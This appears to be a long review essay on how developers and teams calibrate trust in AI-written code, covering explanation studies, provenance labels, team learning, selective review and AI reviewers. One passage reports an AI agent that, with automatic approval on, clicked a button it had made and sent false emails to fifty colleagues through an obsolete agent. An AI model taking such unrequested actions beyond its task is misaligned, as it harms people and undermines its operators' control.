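Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and about 51% of the incorrect ones, a gap of 23 percentage points. The gap was 44 points for reviewer A and zero for reviewer B. Participants' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or not, so they could not use it to identify the incorrect ones.

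The comments did not improve accuracy overall. With poor comments, participants were less accurate than with accurate ones and more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). This seriously challenges the view that explanations can guide trust, because assertions and tests are the sort of compact evidence some researchers want people to review instead of the full code. If programmers accept half of the faulty assertions, reading the evidence may be quicker than reading the code but not much safer.

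But the functions were tiny, and the comments only described what an assertion checked, without the reasons, assumptions and remaining risks that Melo asks for. Kaufman and Murali also watched ten developers think aloud and found that they often compared the parts of an assertion directly with the function's description. A comment that restates the assertion may add little to that comparison, whereas a stated assumption about refunds gives a reviewer something to compare with the shop's policy.

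The harm done by poor explanations also depends on how common they are. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the development of a single codebase written entirely by AI, using Anthropic's Claude. Claude's responses were accurate 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 91.1% when it explained an existing mechanism and 79.4% when it proposed a design fix. Overall, about one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. A reviewer who believed such an explanation would usually be right, but she would need another way to find the exceptions. Tests can help, even if the same AI process produces both the tests and the code. In this project, the process that made the coding errors had also built the tests that caught them before the code was committed. However, such tests can't expose a misreading that they share with the code.

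### Labels that mark code as AI-written

A provenance label is easier to supply than a good explanation because it only has to state who or what wrote the code. Its supporters hope it will prompt reviewers to look more carefully. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, using a camera to track where they looked. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a segment with the label and others saw it without, so the code itself could not explain any difference in how they reviewed it.

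Participants looked at code for longer when it had the label, especially if the code was complex. On one 25-line segment they spent about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. But the length of the jumps their eyes made between resting points did not change. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time without being more thorough. That conclusion may be too strict, because someone who rests her eyes longer on the same lines could be thinking harder about them. Settling this would require knowing whether participants found more faults. The researchers had planted some to make the task realistic but did not score how many participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra attention helped them tell faulty code from sound code.

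The label also changed what some participants looked for, depending on how much they already trusted AI. Twenty said they applied the same criteria to all the code, while 12 adjusted them. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, and those who trusted it less concentrated on logic.

*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence in favour of disclosure. The researchers asked 28 people from a university community, mostly students, to check and repair faulty Copilot code in three Java projects, and told half of them where the code came from. Those who were told found and fixed the faults more successfully. They also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a higher mental workload. Participants who were not told often failed to realise that an AI system had written the code,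 so a label would have given them new information.

The study by Tang and colleagues comes closer than the eye-tracking experiment to measuring whether people can tell faulty code from sound code, because participants had to find real faults. But all the code they checked contained at least one fault, so anyone who suspected everything would have done well. In a real team, that person would also have held up sound changes. The study therefore shows that disclosure can help people catch errors in faulty code, but not that it helps them tell faulty code from sound code. Participants also had up to 20 minutes for each task and had to repair the code, which is more than many reviewers do before approving a change.

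Findings are mixed on whether labels change decisions. Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect, while an earlier study that Tang and colleagues cite found that reviewers were less likely to accept pull requests attributed to machines. Even if labels consistently lowered acceptance, that would not be enough to recommend them, because a general drop in approvals would block good changes along with bad ones.

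Labels also become less informative as AI writes more of the code. Where it writes over 90%, as at Anthropic, nearly every change has the label, so a reviewer learns little from it about which ones to examine. A more specific label, such as one that includes the prompt, might help more. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 participants used the prompt that came with the label. Five checked whether the code did what the prompt asked for, seven used the prompt as documentation to understand the code, and two did both. In the refund case, the reviewer would see from the prompt that the developer never specified how to divide a discount between items, so she would know to check the method the agent chose.

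### Verification without an explanation

An early objection to this view is that developers don't need explanations if they can check the result. Weisz and colleagues interviewed 11 software engineers at a large technology company about a model that translated code from Java to Python. The engineers expected to review and test the model's output as they would a colleague's. One said of other people's code in general, "I don't trust it. I test it." Several had no interest in how the model worked.

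The engineers could accept a translation without an explanation of how the model had produced it, but they were not dismissing explanations of the code, which they still intended to review. Translation is also unusually easy to verify, because the original program shows what the new one should do. If both return the same results on a good range of inputs, that is strong evidence that the translation is right. The shop has no older, correct version of its refund code to compare with the agent's, so somebody has to work out the correct results from the policy.

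The researchers also tried two aids on the engineers. One highlighted code in which the model had low confidence. Engineers thought this could direct their attention, but it also puzzled them, because the model sometimes had low confidence in a bracket or a line that they considered obviously correct. The other aid offered alternative translations of the uncertain pieces, and two engineers found a logical error by comparing them. This is very thin evidence, but it suggests that a useful aid might give engineers something to check the code against, as the alternatives did, whereas the highlighting mainly showed how confident the model was.

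Explanations could work in the same way if reviewers can test them. "Refunds now handle discount codes correctly" gives the shop's reviewer nothing to check, but she can compare "A customer who returns one of three $10 shirts bought with a $5 discount receives $5" with the policy. A worked example like this exposes a wrong rule even if the agent believes the rule is right. However, the agent has to pick a case where the rule matters, since an example in which the customer returns all three shirts would look fine.

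The timing of the explanation may also matter. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites an experiment in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to engage with a task before seeing the AI's answer, although this took more effort. A review tool could apply this by hiding the agent's explanation until the shop's reviewer has entered the refund she expects. If she reads the agent's reasoning first, she may find a $5 refund plausible. The experiments on code have not tested this. To do so, researchers would have to give reviewers both sound and faulty AI-written changes, vary the explanation and its timing, and count how many of each kind the reviewers approve.

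## The view that trust grows through onboarding, shared practice and peer discussion

An explanation attached to a change helps only a reviewer who reads it, and it may repeat the agent's own mistake. Supporters of a third view care more that the reviewer already knows, before the pull request arrives, where this agent tends to go wrong in this codebase. She learns some of that alone, but most of it from colleagues.

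### From one change to a team habit

The argument starts from the fact that a single piece of output shows little about when a tool fails. Suppose the shop's agent makes a particular mistake with discounts in one of every 20 changes to payment code. A developer who has reviewed ten such changes has a 60% chance of not having seen the mistake, and could reasonably conclude that the agent handles discounts well.

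Colleagues can pool what they have seen. If eight developers have each reviewed ten of these changes, the chance that none of them has come across the mistake is below 2%. If reviewers notice only half of the faults, the chance that the whole team is unaware of the problem rises to about 13%. Pooling fails if whoever finds the mistake fixes it without telling anyone.

Next, the team turns the knowledge into a rule, such as working out one partial refund by hand before approving any change to payment code. After a few weeks the rule becomes a habit. Supporters expect habits to hold up better than explanations on a busy afternoon, because developers can follow a habit without reading 300 words. Such afternoons are common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that had ordered its developers to double their output, found that demand for review outgrew capacity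 as AI-written pull requests increased.

The arithmetic of pooling is sound if people notice and report faults. The claims about habits need evidence, because a reviewer who is running late can skip a two-minute calculation as easily as a paragraph of explanation.

### How a team would pass the knowledge on

A new reviewer could first learn about the tool's known failures during onboarding. For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 developers at a large software company, in 27 pairs, and found that developers wanted something similar. Each pair shared a manager, seniority level and main programming language, but one member used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. The typical frequent user was active on 33 days of the two-month observation period, and the typical infrequent user on 5.5.

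Many developers in both groups asked for guidance specific to their own team's work. One called this "AI-onboarding" and wanted a list of tasks that suit the tool, with steps to follow. General training was plentiful but less useful. One developer sometimes had more than ten meetings about AI in one week and did not feel like attending any of them. These developers wanted help with using the tool, not with reviewing its code. To train reviewers, the shop could show each new colleague the agent's $5 refund, the test that passed and the policy that both contradicted.

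Examples from the team's own code can also spread knowledge among longtime team members. Both members of one pair remembered a colleague demonstrating how to prompt the agent to build an interface component in the team's usual pattern. That demonstration showed the tool succeeding, but reviewers also need to see it fail. Some of the company's informal AI champions shared failures. One participant's group exchanged the prompts that worked, "the ones that fail spectacularly, and most importantly, why". According to Miller and colleagues, this openness helped people form realistic expectations.

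Pairing and group review let people compare their reasoning while the code is in front of them. If one reviewer accepts the refund test and the other asks where the $5 came from, the first learns to ask that question too. Miller and colleagues include pair programming in their recommendations, but they did not measure its effect on review. Group review also takes more of reviewers' time, since four people who spend an hour on one change use four hours between them. A team short of reviewers could use it for occasional teaching but not as its normal method.

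Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, reports in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* that a team there holds weekly "agent insight sessions", in which developers share patterns that their agents have identified. These sessions spread the agents' discoveries, but on this view developers also need sessions on the agents' mistakes.

Boonstra's account includes a good candidate for such a session. Boonstra asked an agent to create a button, with automatic approval of its actions switched on. The agent then clicked the button, connected to an obsolete email agent, and sent false messages to fifty colleagues. Boonstra responded by requiring a permission check before an agent uses any tool and by replacing names and email addresses in templates with placeholders. The old agents were also removed. These changes protect everyone, including colleagues who never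 heard the story. Boonstra gives no figures on whether these practices reduced faults, and Google sells AI coding tools, so the account is best read as an illustration.

Written rules can also set out who is responsible for AI-written code. The shop might decide that the developer who prompts the agent must be able to explain every critical case and must repair the code if it fails, while the reviewer is responsible for the refund calculation. This would address Baltes and colleagues' worry that everyone feels less exposed when responsibility is unclear.

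However, a rule can spread a bad habit as easily as a good one. To avoid 12-hour delays between time zones, Boonstra's team lets reviewers approve a change on condition that its tests pass. The agent's refund code passed its tests, so a reviewer at the shop who followed the same rule and didn't notice the $5 would have let the error through.

### What developers learned from strangers online

In *It would work for me too*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of how other people's experience shapes trust in AI coding tools. In July and August 2022, they interviewed 17 developers who had read or posted about the tools on sites such as Reddit, GitHub and YouTube. The researchers concluded that online communities influence trust in two ways, which they call collective sensemaking and community heuristics.

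In collective sensemaking, developers learn what a tool can do from other people's attempts to use it. Participants wanted to see realistic projects, failures as well as successes, and enough detail about the setup to repeat the attempt. One learned from other users that a tool called Kite did badly in some programming languages, and decided to use it with only one language. Another spent more time verifying code after reading about a security breach involving code written by Copilot. A third had seen a video in which Kite both succeeded and failed, so did not expect it to write whole files.

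Exaggerated reports lowered trust. One participant had read that the tool Tabnine wrote 20% to 30% of the code in a file, found that it mostly completed single lines, and stopped using it. Shared experience could therefore raise or lower trust, and calibrating trust requires both. But Cheng and colleagues did not test the tools, so they could not tell whether anyone's trust was at the right level.

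Community heuristics are shortcuts that developers use to judge a piece of code by other people's reactions to it. On the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, for example, they looked at votes, comments and the author's reputation. The researchers designed similar signals for Copilot and showed mock-ups to 11 other developers in August 2022. Beside each suggestion, the mock-ups showed how many people had accepted, edited or rejected it, how they had voted and what their job titles were.

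The developers disagreed about how to interpret the numbers. One thought a high acceptance rate was probably a sign that the code was safe to use. Another objected that other people's acceptance "doesn't have anything to do with my code". A third often rejected suggestions just because the request had been an experiment, which would make the rejection rate misleading. One was reassured that 578 other people had at least seen a suggestion, and was inclined to use it too, though possibly none of them had checked it. An interviewee had already warned that a thousand people may vote for a piece of code while two or three security specialists comment that it is unsafe.

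Collective sensemaking is the better model for code review because it gives the reviewer something to check. If a colleague tells her that the agent gets partial refunds wrong, she can check that calculation, but if she hears only that seven colleagues approved similar changes, she has nothing but their verdict. The study applies only loosely to teams, because its participants had sought out these communities and were judging short suggestions rather than whole pull requests, and Copilot had only just gone on general sale. Teammates have an advantage over strangers because they work on the same code and already know the setup that online posts often leave out.

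### Colleagues and the spread of AI tools

Microsoft's records give some evidence of peer effects that doesn't depend on people's memories. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. Part of the study examined who first tried Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run by typing commands. For each week, the researchers checked which of an engineer's colleagues had used it in the previous 14 days.

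| Colleagues who had recently used Copilot CLI | Increase in the odds that an engineer tried it |
|---|---|
| At least a quarter of regular review partners | 54% |
| The direct manager | 82% |
| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager | 216% |

Each figure is relative to engineers who had no such colleagues using the tool. A 216% increase in odds means that if two in 100 engineers would otherwise have tried the agent in a given week, about six in 100 would.

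Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not tell whether engineers copied their coworkers or whether people who like new tools ended up in the same departments. A manager's use may also signal that the manager expects others to follow. The lowest figure is for review partners, who are best placed to know what is wrong with an agent's code. If detailed knowledge of the tool's performance had driven its spread, review partners might have mattered more. The researchers recorded who used the agent, and working among users doesn't necessarily make anyone better at spotting its faults.

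The same problem limits the work of DORA, Google's research programme on how software teams perform. In *Fostering developers' trust in generative artificial intelligence*, Storer, DeBellis and colleagues (2024) reported that developers trusted AI more if they considered their organisation's code review and testing rigorous. Trust was also higher among those who had more exposure to AI, worked in their preferred programming language or thought their organisation was open about its use of AI. The researchers recommended clear policies, time to experiment and communities where developers can discuss the tools.

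The researchers wanted to increase trust and use. They found it concerning that 39% of developers outside Google had little or no trust in the quality of AI output, but they did not measure how much trust the output deserved, so some of those developers may have been right. They also treated frequent acceptance of AI suggestions as a sign of trust, although Gao and colleagues later found that reported trust in an AI and agreement with it can differ. In the 2025 survey, which had nearly 5,000 respondents (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*), 30% had little or no trust in AI-generated code (Google Cloud, 2025). Even if the two figures are comparable, the drop doesn't show whether developers had become better judges of the code.

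Rigorous review also gives some developers better reason for trust than others. A developer who writes code with an agent can reasonably relax a little if she knows a careful colleague will check it. For that colleague the same reasoning would be circular, because she would be relying on her own care as a reason to be less careful. If she relaxes too, the review is no longer rigorous enough to justify anyone's trust.

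DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) estimated how much different policies increase AI adoption, measured by respondents' estimates of how much of their team's work AI supported. Adoption was 451% higher with an acceptable-use policy and 131% higher where developers had time at work to explore the tools. Mandatory training produced only small increases. The effect of guidelines on when and where to use AI was uncertain. DORA warned that they may reduce adoption at first, perhaps because developers are using more discretion.

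Guidelines of this kind come closest to what calibrated trust requires. If the shop banned its agent from payment code, customers might get more accurate refunds, but an adoption figure would show only that adoption fell. DORA's estimates also concern rules about using AI, so they don't show what happens when a team specifies who is responsible for a faulty change.

The interviews by Miller and colleagues suggest that a team's influence is limited, because teammates can respond differently to the same encouragement. One developer found a co-worker's recommendations very motivating, while another on the same collaborative team remained an infrequent user. The researchers deliberately chose pairs who differed, so they could not estimate how strong team influence usually is.

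The other limit is time. Managers expected developers to work faster with AI tools, and the resulting deadlines left developers no time to learn to use the tools well. Many fell back on familiar methods. The researchers call this the "Productivity Pressure Paradox". It complicates the claim that team habits protect reviewers when time is short, because a team needs some unhurried time to form those habits.

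### Trust between colleagues

Team members also form opinions of the people who prompt the agents. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports on a survey of professional engineers who used AI assistants, conducted in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first round had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, with 95 taking part in both. First-round participants came from 28 countries, and 41% lived in New Zealand.

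Most of the study was about how AI had changed engineers' work. In both rounds, 84% said it had made them more productive. But among those who answered twice, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or the feedback they received on their work rose from 14% to 27%. Their work also shifted from creating code towards verifying it.

The findings on trust between colleagues come from written comments in the second round. One engineer would not risk a professional reputation on an AI's answer without confirming it elsewhere. Another wrote about reviewing code by colleagues who rely heavily on AI: "I trust them much less to know what exactly their code is doing". A third noticed that junior colleagues sometimes pursued unsuitable solutions much further when they used AI unsupervised. Vella and Blincoe interpret verification as a shared responsibility, and suggest that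 teams make AI use visible, adjust their review practices and supervise junior engineers' AI work more deliberately.

These comments show that such distrust exists, but not how common it is or whether it grew over the six months. The researchers did not ask all participants to rate their trust in colleagues. Comments about checking AI output were also mixed. One engineer had been more cautious six months earlier, while another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure.

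Reduced confidence in a colleague can help a reviewer. If the developer who prompted the agent can't say why the rounding step moved, the reviewer has good reason to examine that step herself. But if she starts to distrust everything from that colleague, she may hold up sound changes. Colleagues who expect such treatment may also stop mentioning that they used AI, which the team needs to know.

Reputation may be a weak guide. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 37 participants reviewed code changes. The code author's experience affected where participants looked but not how well they reviewed.

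### Shared mistakes and untested benefits

Developers can pass on mistaken judgments to their teammates as easily as correct ones. The earlier calculation assumed that eight developers had each examined ten changes and reached their own conclusions. Suppose instead that one respected engineer declares the agent reliable on refunds, and the other seven skim its payment code from then on. The team then appears to have eight people's experience with the agent but has only one person's. Each uneventful approval makes the team more confident, although nobody has looked closely enough to find a fault.

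Teams can reduce this risk by having people judge separately before they talk. At a group review, each person could write down the expected refund before anyone speaks, so that a confident colleague can't influence the others' answers. Teams can also start each meeting with a list of faults found since the last one, including those customers reported, instead of asking how people feel about the agent. These are sensible precautions, but none of the studies above tested them.

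The view's central claim is about teams over months, but research on AI coding assistants relies heavily on self-reports and on short studies of individuals, as *AIDev* (2026) notes. Developers who enjoyed a weekly session may sincerely report that it made them better reviewers when it only made them more confident. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 surveys of people who used these tools, nearly all published in 2024 and 2025. Most were short-term, and only four covered quality assurance. The review also found hardly any systematic evaluations of remedies such as policy frameworks.

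Supporters can fairly point out that the Microsoft study used activity records, and that a lack of trials isn't evidence against team practice. But those records only show who opened a tool, so they don't tell us whether anyone's reviews improved.

### When the model changes

Even accurate lessons can go out of date. Of the 95 engineers Vella and Blincoe surveyed twice, 82% changed their combination of AI tools within six months, and the average number of tools per person rose from 1.9 to 2.9. Aleti and colleagues argue that nobody can establish an AI engineer's trustworthiness once and for all, so developers have to keep adjusting their trust.

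Suppose the shop's team reviews 400 of the agent's changes, 100 to payment code and 300 to everything else. Eight are faulty, seven of them in payment code. The team reasonably decides to read payment changes closely and skim the rest. For simplicity, assume that close reading catches every faulty change and skimming catches none. The team would then catch seven faulty changes, and one would reach customers.

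The vendor then installs a better model, which makes only six faulty changes in the next 400. One is in payment code and five are elsewhere, for instance in the code that decides when a discount expires. The team follows its rule, so it stops the first and misses the other five. Customers now meet five times as many faults as before, even though the model has improved. The results look excellent to the team because review found only one fault, down from seven.

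In Lee and See's terms, the team's trust had high specificity, since it distinguished payment code from the rest, but low resolution, since it didn't change when the model did. The team had applied its record to "the agent" in general, though the record covered only one model's work on this codebase.

Lessons about one model may not apply to the next, so one proposal is to label each lesson with the model it came from. When the model changes, the team goes back to reading everything closely until it has a new record. Sharing the work makes this much faster. If 2% of the new model's changes are faulty and close reading catches every fault, a team that reads 150 changes has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. Eight reviewers would need to read about 19 changes each, while a reviewer who learned only from her own experience would have to read all 150. Frequent model changes therefore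 make pooling experience more useful, even though they also make past lessons less reliable. But if close reading catches only half of the faults, the team needs to read about 300 changes, and the vendor may have replaced the model again by then.

The team could also keep checking some of the code that its rule allows it to skim. If it closely read a random 60 of the 300 other changes, it would have about a two-in-three chance of catching at least one of the five faults. Finding one would be enough to show that the rule needed revising. This would add 60 close readings to the 100 for payment changes, which a team with a backlog may be reluctant to take on.

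Lessons about a project can outlast lessons about the model. For example, a shop's policy on dividing a discount between items stays the same whichever model writes the code, so calculating a partial refund by hand remains a useful check. A judgment such as "this agent is good at page layout" may stop being true as soon as the model changes. A team with little time for meetings should therefore discuss the undocumented rules and awkward cases in its own code before it discusses which agent to trust.

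## The view that people should read less and check selectively

The first three views all expect a person to look at every change, if only briefly. Supporters of a fourth view think agents have made this unrealistic. They would have people read the changes that could do serious harm and leave the rest to tests, AI reviewers and analysis tools that look for bugs without running the code.

JetBrains, which sells programming tools including a coding agent, argues for selective review in *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026). A language model presents all its code with the same apparent confidence, so reviewers can't see which lines the model generated with low confidence. Since any line could be wrong, a careful reviewer has to read them all, which becomes impractical as agents submit larger changes. JetBrains therefore wants review tools to show which parts of a change are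 riskiest, so that reviewers can match their effort to the risk.

This could save a lot of time. In the earlier example, a team whose agents opened thirty changes a day needed five reviewers, because each change took 40 minutes and each reviewer had four hours a day. If only five of those changes needed the full 40 minutes, while ten needed 15 minutes and fifteen needed two, the daily total would fall from 20 hours to under six and a half, which two reviewers could manage.

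### How far review holds back the extra code

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares how much AI tools increased coding with how much they increased finished software. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026 and uses Microsoft's records to find out when they adopted each tool. Many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents combined, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions of the software).

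Demirer and colleagues estimate that this pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that each later stage needs. This measures how easily one input can replace the other. A high value means that plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, while zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 0.25, if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI output, a firm would raise its ratio of AI output to human effort by only about 2.5%.

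The effect on production is easier to see in a simplified version of their model with a single stage. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight for illustration. Output is then

Y = (0.5 × C⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if the team doubles its code and also adds 25% more human effort, output rises by 46%.

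The 0.25 estimate covers human effort at every later stage, including managing releases, not just review. Much of the growth also disappears before any reviewer is involved, since 17.3 times the lines yielded only 2.8 times the commits. Some of those lines may be padding, and others may belong to software that few people want. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The study shows that faster coding alone is not enough to produce much more finished software, but it does not show how much speeding up review would help.

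Two Harvard economists, Chen and Stratton, looked at review more directly. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes the November 2026 version of their working paper, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which allowed Chen and Stratton to separate the effect of adoption from general trends. Woodruff gives these results:

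| After a firm adopted coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed work items | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time spent waiting for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

When review became a bottleneck, these firms moved people from coding to reviewing instead of reading less. Review labour grew faster than the number of pull requests, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. Woodruff, who had argued earlier that week that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

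The data came from Jellyfish, which sells analysis of engineering work. Woodruff also points out that firms that pay for such analysis may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures. In its account of an earlier version of the study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, Jellyfish reported no significant increase in features shipped.

The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* relied more on automated review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and by April 2026 the company had almost reached it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and within months automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which supporters of selective reading can cite as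 a sign that automation did no obvious harm. But at the same rate, there were still nearly twice as many reversals per engineer, and the rate doesn't include faults that developers didn't notice.

How much people can read therefore depends on how fast the code grows. Firms with 36% more pull requests could move developers into reviewing. A doubling is harder to handle, and nobody could hire enough reviewers for the 45-fold growth in code that Anthropic reported. Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years and, by Woodruff's account, found that software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and levels off if review keeps its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff worries that managers who see figures like these will be tempted to let models approve more changes, because doing so shortens time to approval whether or not anyone still understands the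 code.

LeadDev, which publishes for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe in 2026. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if review looks overloaded. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More surprisingly, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code the same agents wrote. Only 14% had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

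In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Many teams apparently already read selectively without having agreed on which code to read closely.

### A documentation fix, a refactor and a login change

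*Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, the study behind JetBrains' framework, offers a more deliberate procedure. Researchers from JetBrains and Lund University developed it in workshops with practitioners, 17 of whom took part in the first. The reviewer works through three levels:

1. **Overview.** Diagrams and a guided explanation show what the agent changed and why.
2. **File analysis.** The tool rates the risk of each file and line, treating code that has rarely changed as riskier. A separate AI "judge" marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights.
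3. **Code snippets.** The tool divides the change into chunks, the smallest sets of edits that the team can apply without breaking the program or its tests. It links each chunk to the relevant part of the prompt.

The framework helps reviewers direct their attention but doesn't specify which changes they may leave unread. The shop could add a rule with three risk tiers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough basis for one. It uses further answers from the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, who rated how likely they would be to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks passed. In the table below, a refactor is a change that reorganises code without altering what it does.

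| | Documentation | Refactor | Login and security code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | Low | Medium | High |
| Likely to accept if human-written | 85.4% | 52.3% | 8.4% |
| Likely to accept if AI-written | 66.9% | 19.7% | 5.4% |
| What the shop's reviewer reads | Overview | Overview and risky chunks | Every line and the code around it |

For the documentation fix, an agent corrects a misspelt setting in the shop's developer guide. The overview shows that it changed one text file and no program code. An automated check confirms that the corrected setting exists, and the reviewer approves the change in two minutes. If the agent had also reworded the guide's description of how the shop divides discounts, the change would belong in a higher tier, because the next developer or agent to work on refunds might treat that description as the policy.

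For the refactor, an agent splits the refund function into three smaller ones and states that every refund will stay the same. The shop tests this by running last year's returns through the old and new code, and the results match. At the second level, the tool flags the rounding step because nobody has changed it for three years. The third level separates the edits to rounding from a large chunk that only moves and renames code. The reviewer skims the large chunk and reads the rounding edits closely. She finds that the new code rounds each refund separately, so a customer who returns the three shirts from the $25 order one at a time gets back $24.99. This didn't show up in the comparison because nobody returned a discounted order that way last year.

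For the login change, an agent edits four lines so that customers stay logged in for 30 days instead of one. The shop requires the developer responsible for login code to review every change to it, whatever colour the AI judge shows. She uses the overview to find what else depends on the length of a session, then reads the four lines and the code around them. She asks what happens when a customer resets a stolen password. The reset code has never ended existing sessions, so a thief who was already logged in used to lose access within a day. With the new setting, the thief would keep it for up to a month. The agent didn't touch the reset code, so a tool that rated only the changed lines would not have flagged the problem.

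In a follow-up survey, 43 practitioners watched a video of a prototype, and 63% expected it to reduce their overall review effort. About a third of the 43 had taken part in an earlier workshop. None of them reviewed code with the prototype, so their answers don't show whether it would help them find faults.

### When the sorting is wrong

Selective reading fails if a dangerous change is classed as low-risk. In LeadDev's survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the system's design and how far any damage could spread.

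Automatic risk ratings can also be wrong. The framework treats frequently changed code as less risky, but the shop edits its discount code for every promotion, and mistakes there cost money. Code may also change often because it keeps breaking. If the shop's agents submit five high-risk changes a day and even 5% of them are rated low-risk, about five a month get only a two-minute review. The team may not notice, because nobody reads those changes closely enough to catch the wrong rating.

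Supporters can answer that reviewers make fewer such errors when they follow simple rules than when they judge case by case. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules, databases and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote them. A rule based on where the code sits would have flagged the login change despite its size. When a change falls between tiers, the team can choose the higher one. It can also closely read a random sample of changes in the low tier.

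CodeRabbit follows a version of this itself. Gill said most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, and the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers ship risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. Gill gave no defect figures to show how well this works. Few other companies could supply them either, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

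Selective checking also doesn't create more experts. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton found that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. If only one developer on a team understands the login code, she still has to review every change to it. Selective checking spares her the documentation fixes, but if agents submit twice as many login changes, her queue will still grow.

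### AI reviewers and the faults they miss

In LeadDev's survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This catches false alarms but not the faults the AI reviewer overlooks, which may be the bigger problem. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three of Anthropic's models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests, and 35 as correct. The models could run their own tests, and each reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

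| Model and effort | Accepted, of 55 wrong changes | Rejected, of 35 correct changes | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Opus at high effort missed the fewest faults, but it still accepted 45% of the wrong changes, along with 94% of the correct ones. Shen and colleagues calculated that roughly one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, about one in eleven of the changes Opus accepted would still be wrong. The improvement is worth the twelve cents it costs, but it isn't large enough to justify accepting login code without reading it.

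The real miss rate may be lower, because some of the acceptances may have been right. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those 32, the sample was too small to show that more effort helped. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI reviewer check every change, so they had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the misses.

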